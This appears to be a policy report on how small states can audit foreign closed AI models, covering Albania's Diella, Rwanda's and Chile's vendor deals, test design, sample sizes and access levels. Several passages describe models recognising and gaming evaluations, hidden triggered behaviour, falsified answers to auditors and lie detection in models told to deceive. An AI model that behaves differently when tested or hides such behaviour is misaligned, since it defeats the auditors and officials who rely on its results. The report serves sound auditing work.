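# How governments with little machine-learning expertise can audit the foreign AI systems they buy

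## What does a small state buy when it buys a closed AI model, and what would it need to check?

Many governments now use large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in their public services to answer citizens' questions, draft documents and help officials write software. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make the strongest models, so a smaller state that wants one usually gets it from a foreign supplier.

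The vendor of a closed model sells access to it. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that a developer's computers adjust while training it on huge amounts of text. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. The vendor keeps the weights secret, so customers can use the model only as a service or in a sealed installation. Most use the service, in which their software sends requests to the vendor's servers and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, usually without the training data.

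With ordinary software, a buyer can sometimes have an expert read the source code. An AI model can't be inspected in a comparable way, because its weights are billions of numbers from which researchers can still only partly work out what it will do. Most checks therefore rely on behavioural testing, which means judging a model only by its answers to chosen inputs, and on whatever the vendor agrees to disclose.

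### What Albania, Rwanda and Chile agreed to

The best-known case is Diella, a chatbot that Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) put on e-Albania, the country's portal for online public services, in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave Diella the title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and promised public tenders free of corruption. Diella uses an American model. TIME reported in October 2025 that AKSHI and Microsoft made Diella by fine-tuning a version of OpenAI's GPT, which means training the existing model further on chosen examples. GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* also traces Diella to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models.

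Diella's planned role in procurement is narrower than the title suggests. TIME listed four tasks: drafting a contract's terms of reference, specifying who may bid, setting a ceiling price and checking the documents that bidders submit. A human procurement expert is to sign off on each one. AKSHI's director of AI, Enio Kaso, told TIME that "everything is technically logged and monitored", and McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a law firm's overview, describes an audit trail for tracing how a decision was made. Such a trail is useful because it can preserve what officials asked, what the model answered and who approved it, but it cannot establish that the model performed well or that the same model was used from one tender to the next.

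In 2024 Albania amended its procurement law to allow AI in drafting requests for proposals, running electronic auctions, handling complaints and monitoring contracts. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, found no rules in the amendments on how the state will buy such a system, how anyone will monitor it or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. AKSHI had not answered Brojka's questions about this by May 2026. Brojka also understands that AKSHI will buy a different system for procurement, in which case Diella may never handle a tender. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, cites a decree of 19 September 2025 by which Rama took responsibility for the virtual minister's establishment and functioning. It is less clear who is responsible for the technology. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told DW that the public does not know what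 data Diella relies on or who maintains it. None of these accounts describes any right for Albania to test or audit the OpenAI model that Diella runs on.

Rwanda's arrangement is broader and less visible to the public. In February 2026 the government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic, government developer teams get Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, training and API credits (prepaid use of the models). The company will also support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal mortality. An earlier education agreement, now part of the memorandum, included 2,000 Claude licences for educators and a learning assistant for eight African countries. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation,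 describes the same arrangement and promises "secure and effective" integration into public services. Neither announcement mentions testing, audits or notice of changes to the models. The memorandum itself may cover these, but a Rwandan teacher or nurse can't tell from the announcements.

Chile has so far bought nothing. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*), and the two sides will settle later what each provides. The newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page text, and its account appears in Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The two sides will explore using ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and other products, and OpenAI's representatives will join monthly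 working sessions with the ministry. The memorandum sets no minimum purchase and leaves the terms for data processing and information security to "future contracts". El Mercurio's account includes no right to test or audit.

The first stage of Chile's agreement with OpenAI is free, but public bodies will pay if they develop specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) reported that the agreement also has a confidentiality provision, as opposition politicians took the matter to the comptroller general, who reviews the legality of state acts. 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026) reported that the comptroller gave the ministry ten working days to reply. Lincolao says the memorandum involves neither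 sharing data nor hiring services, and that any commercial relationship would go through a public tender, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026).

If that holds, Chile is in the best position of the three to ask for audit rights, because it can still write them into the tender. ChileCompra, the state purchasing body, already publishes recommendations for agencies that buy AI projects. The risk is that by the time of the tender, one company will have paid to train many officials on its products, and rival bids will seem disruptive.

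Larger states also make arrangements of this kind. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) reports that officials in Britain's technology department describe their arrangements with AI vendors as "collaborations" and not as "procurement". A collaboration may lack the written requirements, acceptance criteria and complaints process for losing bidders that normally come with a tender. A government can then come to depend on a product every day without ever having written down what the product must do.

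### Who stands between the model and the ministry

Two other parties usually come between a model's developer and the official who uses it. A cloud host runs the model in its data centres, and an integrator builds the application that people see. In Albania, the developer is OpenAI, the host is Microsoft and the integrator is AKSHI.

Suppose a citizen asks on e-Albania how to register a house. The integrator's software attaches a system prompt, which contains standing instructions the citizen never sees, such as "answer in Albanian, refer only to official services". It may also add passages from official documents. It then sends the question and these additions through the API to the host, where the model produces an answer. Filters on either side may block or alter the text before it reaches the screen.

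| Link | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, training data, internal test results; customers' requests if it runs the service itself or the host passes them on | The model, by releasing new versions and retiring old ones |
| Cloud host | Requests and answers as they pass through, and stored copies if the contract allows storage | The version it serves, the filters around it, the data centre it uses |
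| Local integrator | The system prompt, its own logs, the examples it used for fine-tuning | The prompt, the added documents, the choice of model |
| Ministry | Answers on the screen, and any logs the integrator shares | Its own rules for staff, such as human sign-off |

An update is a change at any of the upper three links, and the ministry may learn of it only when the answers change. If the e-Albania chatbot began to refuse questions about house registration, the cause could be a new model version, a stricter filter, an edited prompt or a missing document, and an official could not tell which from the screen. Fine-tuning the model would not help much. AKSHI could choose the training examples, but a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a cloud service does not normally receive the resulting weights.

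The chain can be shorter when a government does its own integration, as Rwanda's developer teams in effect will. The government can then see all the prompts and logs for whatever they build. But the code that officials write with Claude Code will stay in government systems whatever happens to the memorandum, so somebody has to check that code too.

The state agency that deploys the model needs watching as well as the foreign company that supplies it. Politiko reported a criminal case over alleged tender manipulation at AKSHI, in which the accused include businessmen suspected of issuing fictitious invoices or taking part in sham competitions. These allegations concern contracts, not Diella's answers. But AKSHI writes Diella's instructions, and an audit that examined only OpenAI's model would miss any problems in them.

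### What an auditor can get access to

Researchers who study AI audits distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Any customer has this from the first day, within the vendor's terms of use. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of the words in an answer. These can help an auditor tell whether the model gave "eligible" a much higher probability than "not eligible" or rated the two almost equally likely, even though the displayed answer would be the same in both cases.

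White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity. It requires specialists and expensive hardware, and for a closed model, the vendor must also be willing to open up its most valuable asset. With outside-the-box access, the auditor reads documents, logs, training details and internal test results, and questions staff. This can be combined with any of the other kinds of access. It may be the most underrated kind for a small buyer, because tax inspectors and state auditors already do much of the same sort of work. But it depends entirely on the vendor's cooperation and on having someone who can recognise an evasive answer.

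A government may have several kinds of access at once. AKSHI can fully inspect its own prompts, logs and fine-tuning examples while having only black-box access, or little more, to the model that generates the answers.

### Six questions for the buyer

A ministry needs answers to narrow questions about its own use of a model, not a general verdict on whether the model is "safe" or "trustworthy". Six questions cover most of what can go wrong.

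1. Does the model do the task well in the local language and law? High scores on English-language tests are weak evidence about Albanian tender rules. Here the ministry has an advantage over the vendor, since its own staff know what a correct answer looks like.

2. Does it treat groups fairly? Brojka warns that a model trained on a limited record of past tenders might discriminate against small firms, and that one trained on tenders decided by hidden corruption would go on favouring the same bidders. A single answer rarely gives this away. Someone has to compare many similar cases.

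3. Where do the data go? Every request leaves a trail with the integrator and the host, and perhaps the developer. The buyer needs to know who stores it, for how long, in which country, and whether anyone trains new models on it. The answers on the screen hold no clue to any of this.

4. Is the model in use the one that was tested? Vendors update their services often. Model substitution, serving a different model or a changed version under the name of the one that was tested, can make last year's test results worthless without anyone having lied.

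5. Does the model contain hidden behaviour that serves someone else? Hidden behaviour appears only under particular conditions, so ordinary tests miss it, and it may be planted or accidental. One imaginable case is a procurement model that marks bids higher when they contain a certain phrase.

6. Will it still be available next year? A vendor can retire a model, raise its price or fall out with the customer. Its home government has interests as well: a US Commerce Department programme to promote American AI exports supports the Chilean partnership, as OpenAI announced, and a government that promotes an export can also restrict it.

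Public debate tends to focus on only one of these. In Chile the criticism has centred on data. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reports that the memorandum does not authorise OpenAI to use state databases, but the researcher Claudia López warned there that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with a single provider. Her worry is sound, and it concerns availability as much as privacy, because a state that has put everything with one company will find it hard to leave. Even with a perfect data clause, however, Chile would still not know whether the model gives correct advice on Chilean pensions.

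### Audits and the things that resemble them

Vendors and ministries use "audit" loosely. In this report, an audit is an examination of a particular system against stated criteria, by people who have access to the evidence they need and are free to report that the system failed. In a third-party audit, the auditors work for neither the vendor nor the buyer.

A certificate records that something met a standard on a certain date, so its usefulness depends on what was assessed. Many certificates cover how a company manages its processes, and a well-run company can still sell a model that handles Kinyarwanda badly. A vendor's own report, such as the safety documentation that AI developers publish with new models, may contain far more technical detail than any outsider could produce, but the vendor chose the tests and decided what to publish. Kaso's assurance about Diella is also a vendor's own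 report, since AKSHI built the system.

In a trial, officials use the system for a period on real or realistic work. This is a good way to learn whether staff find the tool useful and whether it makes common, obvious mistakes, but it is poor at catching rare failures or uneven treatment of groups, and nearly useless for detecting hidden behaviour. Chile's free first stage could serve as a trial, rather than something closer to a demonstration, if the ministry decided in advance what result would count as failure.

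All of this takes people, and a government with little expertise may still have some. Albania has an agency that can run a national portal, write system prompts and fine-tune a commercial model. Its Public Procurement Agency told Brojka that staff receive periodic training on technology, including AI, but Brojka could not establish whether this covers the use of AI in public administration. Procurement experts told Brojka that such training is badly needed.

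A state with little expertise has lawyers who can read a contract, caseworkers who can grade answers and some engineers who can connect software to an API. It lacks people who can design a statistically sound test, examine a model's internal activity, or challenge a vendor's engineers when their explanation is flawed. The few people who nearly have these skills often work at the agency that built the application, as at AKSHI, and would be examining their own work.

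## What can a ministry learn by testing the model's behaviour itself?

With black-box access alone, a ministry can find out whether a model does the job and whether it treats similar people alike. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any auditor should have at least this access, partly because the evidence comes directly from the system, so nobody can dispute its origin. They acknowledge that the system's answers alone can't establish what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

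The hard part is running a meaningful test. If a pensions office wants a chatbot to tell citizens whether they qualify for a pension and which forms to file, people who know pensions do most of the testing, and someone who can program does the rest.

| Step | Who does it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Draw past cases from the files | Caseworkers, with advice on sampling | Picking memorable cases, then quoting the result as an error rate |
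| Write the correct answers | Caseworkers | Copying the old decision, which may have been wrong |
| Keep the set secret | One named official | Sending the vendor "a few examples" |
| Run the questions through the real channel | Programmer | Testing the bare model without the office's own prompt and documents |
| Grade blind | Caseworkers, after the programmer has hidden the labels | Letting the project team grade its own chatbot |
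| Repeat | Programmer | Counting ten runs of one question as ten cases |

### Choosing the cases and writing the answers

The office should draw its main test set at random from recent files, remove the names, and turn each file into the question the citizen might have asked. Without a random draw, the office can't estimate how often the chatbot will fail in service.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group. In June 2026 they asked each chatbot 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions and five contained false or disputed claims. The researchers chose the states partly because election rules there had recently changed, and they warn that their results describe those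 harder conditions, not the whole country.

Hard cases belong in a second set of questions with its own score, because chatbots often give wrong answers where a rule has changed. All six chatbots said, in at least one of the two languages, that officials could reject a Pennsylvania postal ballot merely because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A pensions office knows which of its rules changed last year and can write questions about them.

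The wording of test questions also matters. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 4 of 36 answers explained it. Officials who write test questions from memory tend to ask about a rule directly because they know it exists. Citizens usually don't know, so their letters and call records are a better source of test questions.

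Caseworkers should write the correct answers before anyone has seen the model's. The answer key for the voting test included the relevant deadlines, exceptions and pending legal changes as well as the basic fact. Old decisions make a poor answer key, because the official may have erred or applied a rule that no longer exists. Writing 300 answers at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, and a second caseworker should check them. Where the two disagree, the office's staff probably apply a rule inconsistently, and it is useful to find this out before the model starts to apply it.

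### Keeping the questions from the vendor

A vendor that has the test questions can tune its product to them, even without meaning to cheat, and a model's training data may include published questions. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, the results depended on who chose the tests. The model was about level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about level with an eight-month-old one on CAISI's own selection, which included unpublished tests (CAISI, 2026).

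Two sets of programming tasks illustrate the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private, they scored 44% and 60%. Leaked questions may partly explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but the two sets also test different skills, and developers tend to report the tests on which their models do well. CAISI committed to its selection of tests before it saw any results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

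The first run on a closed model partly gives up the test's secrecy, because every question goes to the vendor's or the host's servers, but the office never has to send the answer key. The office can also hold back a third of its cases for the next version of the model or for a dispute. If the chatbot later does much worse on the reserved cases than on the old ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

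### Running the test where citizens will use the chatbot

The programmer should send the questions through the portal that citizens will use, or through an exact copy with the same system prompt, documents and filters. Testers often use the developer's API because it is quicker, but vendors then object. AI Democracy Projects (2024) tested chatbots on election questions with the help of election officials and other experts, and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. According to VOA, Meta complained that the testers had used an API instead of its public product.

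The objection is self-interested but fair. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six chatbots, and they concede that voters might see different answers, because a company may add instructions, filters and election safeguards only to its consumer product. A single setting, such as web search, can make a large difference. In their test, only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and fewer than a tenth of those in Spanish were. The model had probably not searched the web for these answers.

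Some testers change the configuration on purpose. When the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to find out the most the models could do. The pensions office instead wants to know what a pensioner will read on the screen, so it should leave every filter on.

Public bodies offer free software for this step. Inspect, from the UK institute, sends a set of questions to a model, records the answers and applies a scoring rule. CAISI used it for part of its DeepSeek evaluation. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes Moonshot, which dates from 2024 and has a web interface for people who don't program. (It has no connection with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.) An office should check the date of Moonshot's latest release before building on it. A programmer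 will probably have to write some code to connect either tool to a government portal.

Before the real test, the programmer should check that the set-up works. CAISI did this by repeating one of DeepSeek's published tests and confirming that it got the same score. An office can do the same with a few questions whose answers it has already seen on the live portal.

Running the test cases through a model costs little. CAISI lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.74 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $3.48 per million written, so 2,180 cases, each with 3,000 tokens read and 500 written, would cost about $15. Even a model twenty times as expensive would cost less than the caseworkers' time.

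### Repeating it

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single run is a snapshot, as de la Fuente and colleagues say of their own test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Testers who had tried only once would probably have concluded that it couldn't complete the attack.

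For a pensions chatbot, running each question three times is a reasonable start. If a citizen could ask the same question on Monday and Tuesday and get a yes and then a no, the office has a problem even when the average score looks good.

Repeating a test over months can also reveal changes in the product. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). Few ministries could do that, but much smaller efforts also detect changes. States United's *AI and Elections* tracked ChatGPT's and Google's AI answers on voting, and around 2 February 2026 Google began replacing some written summaries with bare lists of links, so the results of a test finished in January would no longer have matched what many voters saw.

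### Grading without knowing who answered

The programmer should shuffle the answers and hide who or what wrote each one, because graders who know that a machine wrote an answer may be harsher or more lenient with it. It helps to mix in answers from the office's own staff, since an 8% error rate means little until the office knows how often its caseworkers err on the same questions. Two people should separately grade each answer, or at least a sample of them, so that the office can measure how often they disagree.

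The office must also decide in advance what counts as failure, because the reported failure rate depends on it. In the English half of the voting test, 12% of the answers to ordinary questions were outdated or wrong. Another 16% or so had the core fact right but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, so the failure rate is 12% or 29%, depending on whether omissions count. The definition matters even more in a May 2026 test by the company Forum AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the chatbots' election answers contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. For pensions, a sensible rule is to count an answer as a failure if a citizen who followed it could lose money or miss a deadline.

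Grading is slow, so testers increasingly use another AI model to do it. That model may make the same mistakes as the one it grades. All six chatbots in the voting test gave the outdated answer about Pennsylvania's envelopes, so any of them might have marked it correct. De la Fuente and colleagues reduced this risk on ordinary questions by giving the grading model the answer key and having seven analysts decide the final grades.

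The model graded the 600 answers to questions with false claims, and a hand check of 5% of them put its accuracy between 92% and 100%. That sample, about 30 answers, is too small to reveal much about rare grading mistakes. An office that uses an AI grader should check a larger random sample, including answers the grader marked as correct. It should also avoid grading with the vendor's own model, because that would mean sending the vendor the answer key.

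### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the chatbot answers 300 randomly drawn cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call the general version the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3 divided by n after n cases without an error. After 50 such cases the limit is almost 6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

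The same rule helps with interpreting other people's tests. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on the 41 tasks set by the British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI), but its true success rate on tasks of that sort could still be as high as about 7%. The institutes attach a wider margin of error to Kimi K3's overall score because it rests on only those 41 tasks.

The model will usually make some errors. If 30 of 300 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 10%, and the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. This range holds only if the 300 cases are separate. If they are rewordings of ten questions, the office learns only how the model handles those ten.

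Small tests also favour whichever conclusion the tester presumes at the start. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which the tester presumes one thing and needs strong evidence to reject it, much as a court presumes innocence. Suppose the contract allows a 1% error rate and the office tests 50 cases. If the office presumes that the chatbot complies, it needs at least three errors to reject that presumption at the usual 5% threshold. A chatbot with a true error rate of 5%, five times what the contract allows, would then pass more than half the time. If the office instead presumes that the chatbot doesn't comply, even 50 correct answers out of 50 are not enough to reject that presumption. The buyer should state in writing that the vendor has to overcome this second presumption, and should expect to test at least 300 cases.

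Fairness takes more. Suppose the office suspects that the chatbot wrongly turns away 25% of applicants from one region and 20% from another. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists (statisticians call this 80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of cases for each group is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

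where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% power. Both groups together need about 2,180 cases. A gap twice as wide, 20% against 30%, takes only about 290 per group.

The office can use fewer test cases if the programmer submits each application twice, changing only the name or the region. This method works much better on software than on people. Most pairs will get the same decision, and the office looks at those that don't. If 6% of pairs go against the first region only and 1% against the second only, the gap is again five percentage points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it. But swapping the name tests only the effect of the name. A chatbot that mishandles a dialect, or a type of farm income common in one region, will still pass, so the office also needs some real cases from each group.

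### What happens in the local language

The chatbots did worse in Spanish than in English, even though Spanish is among the best-documented languages in the world. In the voting test, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones. With 900 answers in each language, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Omissions caused almost two thirds of it. The Spanish answers more often gave the right core fact but left out exceptions or deadlines that a voter would need. They were no shorter than the English ones, so a manager who skimmed them would have missed the omissions. Literal translation also led some Spanish answers to confuse electoral terms, such as those for polling places and county election offices.

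The results for single chatbots are less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, but with a separate sample of 150 questions in each language, a drop of that size could be due to chance. Its five-point lead over Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in English could be too, so a lead like that is not enough for an office to rank one vendor above another.

Models have far less text to learn from in Albanian and Kinyarwanda than in Spanish, so a ministry in Albania or Rwanda should expect a gap at least as large until its own test shows otherwise. It can measure the gap by giving the chatbot the same cases in English and in the local language. Native speakers should write the local version, because machine-translated questions would test the chatbot on phrasing that few citizens use.

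A model's answers about politics can also change with the language of the question. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Kimi model, and compared its answers on sensitive subjects with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The answers matched about 26% of the points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes an audit in which the group Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Policy Genome found that DeepSeek's answers varied with the language of the question. Seven questions are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are enough to show that testing only in English is inadequate.

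### What governments have found in Chinese chatbots

In 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau inspected five Chinese chatbots, checking both the security of the apps and what they wrote (Taipei Times, 2025). The five were DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. The inspectors tested security against an existing Taiwanese standard for mobile apps, which has 15 indicators. Tongyi failed 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan 9 and DeepSeek 8, according to Particle.news' *Taiwan's NSB Flags Security Breaches, Pro-China Bias in Five China-Made AI Models*. The apps asked for users' locations, collected screenshots and forced people to accept unreasonable privacy terms. In what the chatbots wrote, the bureau found propaganda, historical bias and disinformation. Three days after the first report, a deputy minister told legislators that government agencies may not use Chinese-made AI applications,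 Taipei Times reported.

A small state could copy the first part fairly easily, since it requires security technicians and a published checklist but no expertise in machine learning. Its findings concern phone apps and would not apply to a ministry that ran DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers, though the findings on content might. In *The use of Chinese artificial intelligence chatbots presents challenges*, Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) also warns that DeepSeek and Qwen put personal data at risk and give answers in line with the Chinese government's ideology.

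A test that counts only refusals can miss most of a model's political slant. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the model-evaluation company Vals AI, put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. The recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. Some Chinese models sharply criticised the Chinese government, however, and some non-Chinese models repeated its narratives. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, although the Chinese models shifted much more. Telling Chinese models that they were working for a US company generally reduced their slant.

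Ozerov's most useful finding for a ministry may be that, on some routine tasks, models including OpenAI's latest image model inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. An office that uses a model to draft letters or maps should therefore test it on those tasks as well as on political questions.

Governments that can't run such tests have relied on those CAISI publishes. These are technically careful, but CAISI is part of the American government, which is promoting a competing product. When NIST announced CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to declare that "American AI dominates". A foreign reader can reasonably trust the scores and still question whether the tests were chosen impartially.

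The supply is also unreliable. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that American testing of Chinese models had been slow and sporadic. CAISI had once tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, the official wrote, but the results languished inside the government. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center has also stopped publishing its research.

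### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if something in the question suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it sometimes shows in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Until recently it was mainly a problem with American models. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from showing almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

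The format of a question can make a model more likely to reason about which answer the tester expects. When Ozerov made models answer yes or no instead of in their own words, they did this far more often, and the results changed, sometimes substantially. Yes-or-no questions are convenient for a ministry because a computer can grade them, but unless the chatbot will have to answer such questions in service, they may measure only how the model behaves when it is being tested.

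Here the pensions office has an advantage over a professional laboratory. Its questions come from real files, in citizens' own words, and reach the chatbot through the ordinary portal. The programmer can spread them over several weeks among live questions, since 300 tidy queries from one account in one night look like a test. The office can also give the model 200 cases twice, once as ordinary letters and once as an obvious exam, and compare the answers. A clear difference would be a reason to distrust the exam score. Similar answers would be mildly reassuring, although the model might have recognised both versions as tests. The office usually can't check this, because vendors of closed models often show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning.

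The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same is true of models from any country. Three hundred well-chosen test cases will expose a chatbot that often answers pension questions wrongly, but they will almost certainly not trigger hidden behaviour.

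## Which faults can be found only with the vendor's cooperation?

Some faults don't show up in the answers a ministry can collect. To look for them, the ministry has to ask the vendor for more access, such as to the model's internal signals, its weights or records of its training. Vendors resist because this access can expose trade secrets and sometimes personal data, and a small customer can't press many such requests. The ministry should therefore know in advance which kind of access reveals which fault.

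### What an auditor gains from seeing inside

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating auditors that differed in how much of the model they could see, how many queries they could send and how much computing power they had. Each simulated auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which the researchers trained to recognise one kind of fault and then tested on new cases.

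A neural network processes its input in layers, each passing numbers to the next until the last produces an answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer or, for a language model, a summary of the word probabilities. The researchers then added the numbers from the hidden layers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the answer.

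This access hardly helped in measuring fairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into "yes" and "no", and had the probe estimate how far each one's average predictions differed between two groups. With all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two groups' average answers. A pensions office that suspects its chatbot of treating regions differently should therefore run more test cases rather than examine the weights.

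In the test of falsified answers, the developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent, and the probe had to identify the false reports. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

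With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the answer added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input another 0.05. With access to all three, the average was still only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but mainly when the probe had access to more than the yes-or-no answers.

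The third task used four real open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Their replies came from an existing dataset, in which each model was asked whether statements were true and was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

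A probe with 100 example conversations and the activity of one hidden layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 conversations and no hidden-layer activity scored 0.90. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, the score was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although scores for Mistral, one of the four models, kept improving with deeper layers. This could help a government in negotiations, because one layer's activity is a much smaller request than the weights, and a vendor could supply it without handing over the model.

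The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and only 0.67 on others. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the detectors for two models did no better than chance. Extra training examples usually made detection of new kinds slightly worse, probably because the detectors learned details specific to those examples. They are therefore poorly suited to a government that worries about an unknown fault in a foreign model.

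Even a high AUROC can mislead an official who has to act on a detector's flags. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The detector flags 90 of them, along with about 5,000 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five numbers as input and fewer than 1,000 weights each, so 100 queries could cover much of what they might ever receive. No number of queries could do the same for a language model, which accepts any text. But a chatbot's paragraph gives an auditor far more to check than a single "yes" or "no", so falsified answers may be easier to spot than they were here. The broad pattern will probably hold for larger models, but the exact numbers probably won't.

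### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors who can only query the system have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss faults that appear only on inputs they didn't try. They also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it.

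White-box access lets auditors use the model's internal signals to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also trace a failure to its source, or train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities it did not show in the test.

Cen and Alur instead ask what an auditor can reasonably demand. They find that access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights is inadequate alone, because the same data or design can produce models that behave very differently. An auditor needs the finished model to see how it behaves. The auditor can test it from outside without seeing trade secrets, can reuse the same test after the vendor changes the design, and may not need much technical skill. These are strong advantages for a small state. Cen and Alur call this black-box access only a minimum, so the two papers disagree less than their titles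 suggest.

A language model that can recognise a test may behave differently during an audit than in practice. Cen and Alur say this of human recruiters, but argue that a black-box test of an AI system is guaranteed to reflect how it behaves in practice. Their argument holds for a simple classifier, but not for a language model that can recognise a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that, for such models, a test without failures is no longer strong evidence that the model is sound. The paper proposes that auditors look in the model's internal activity for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, which requires white-box access.

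### Why random tests miss hidden behaviour

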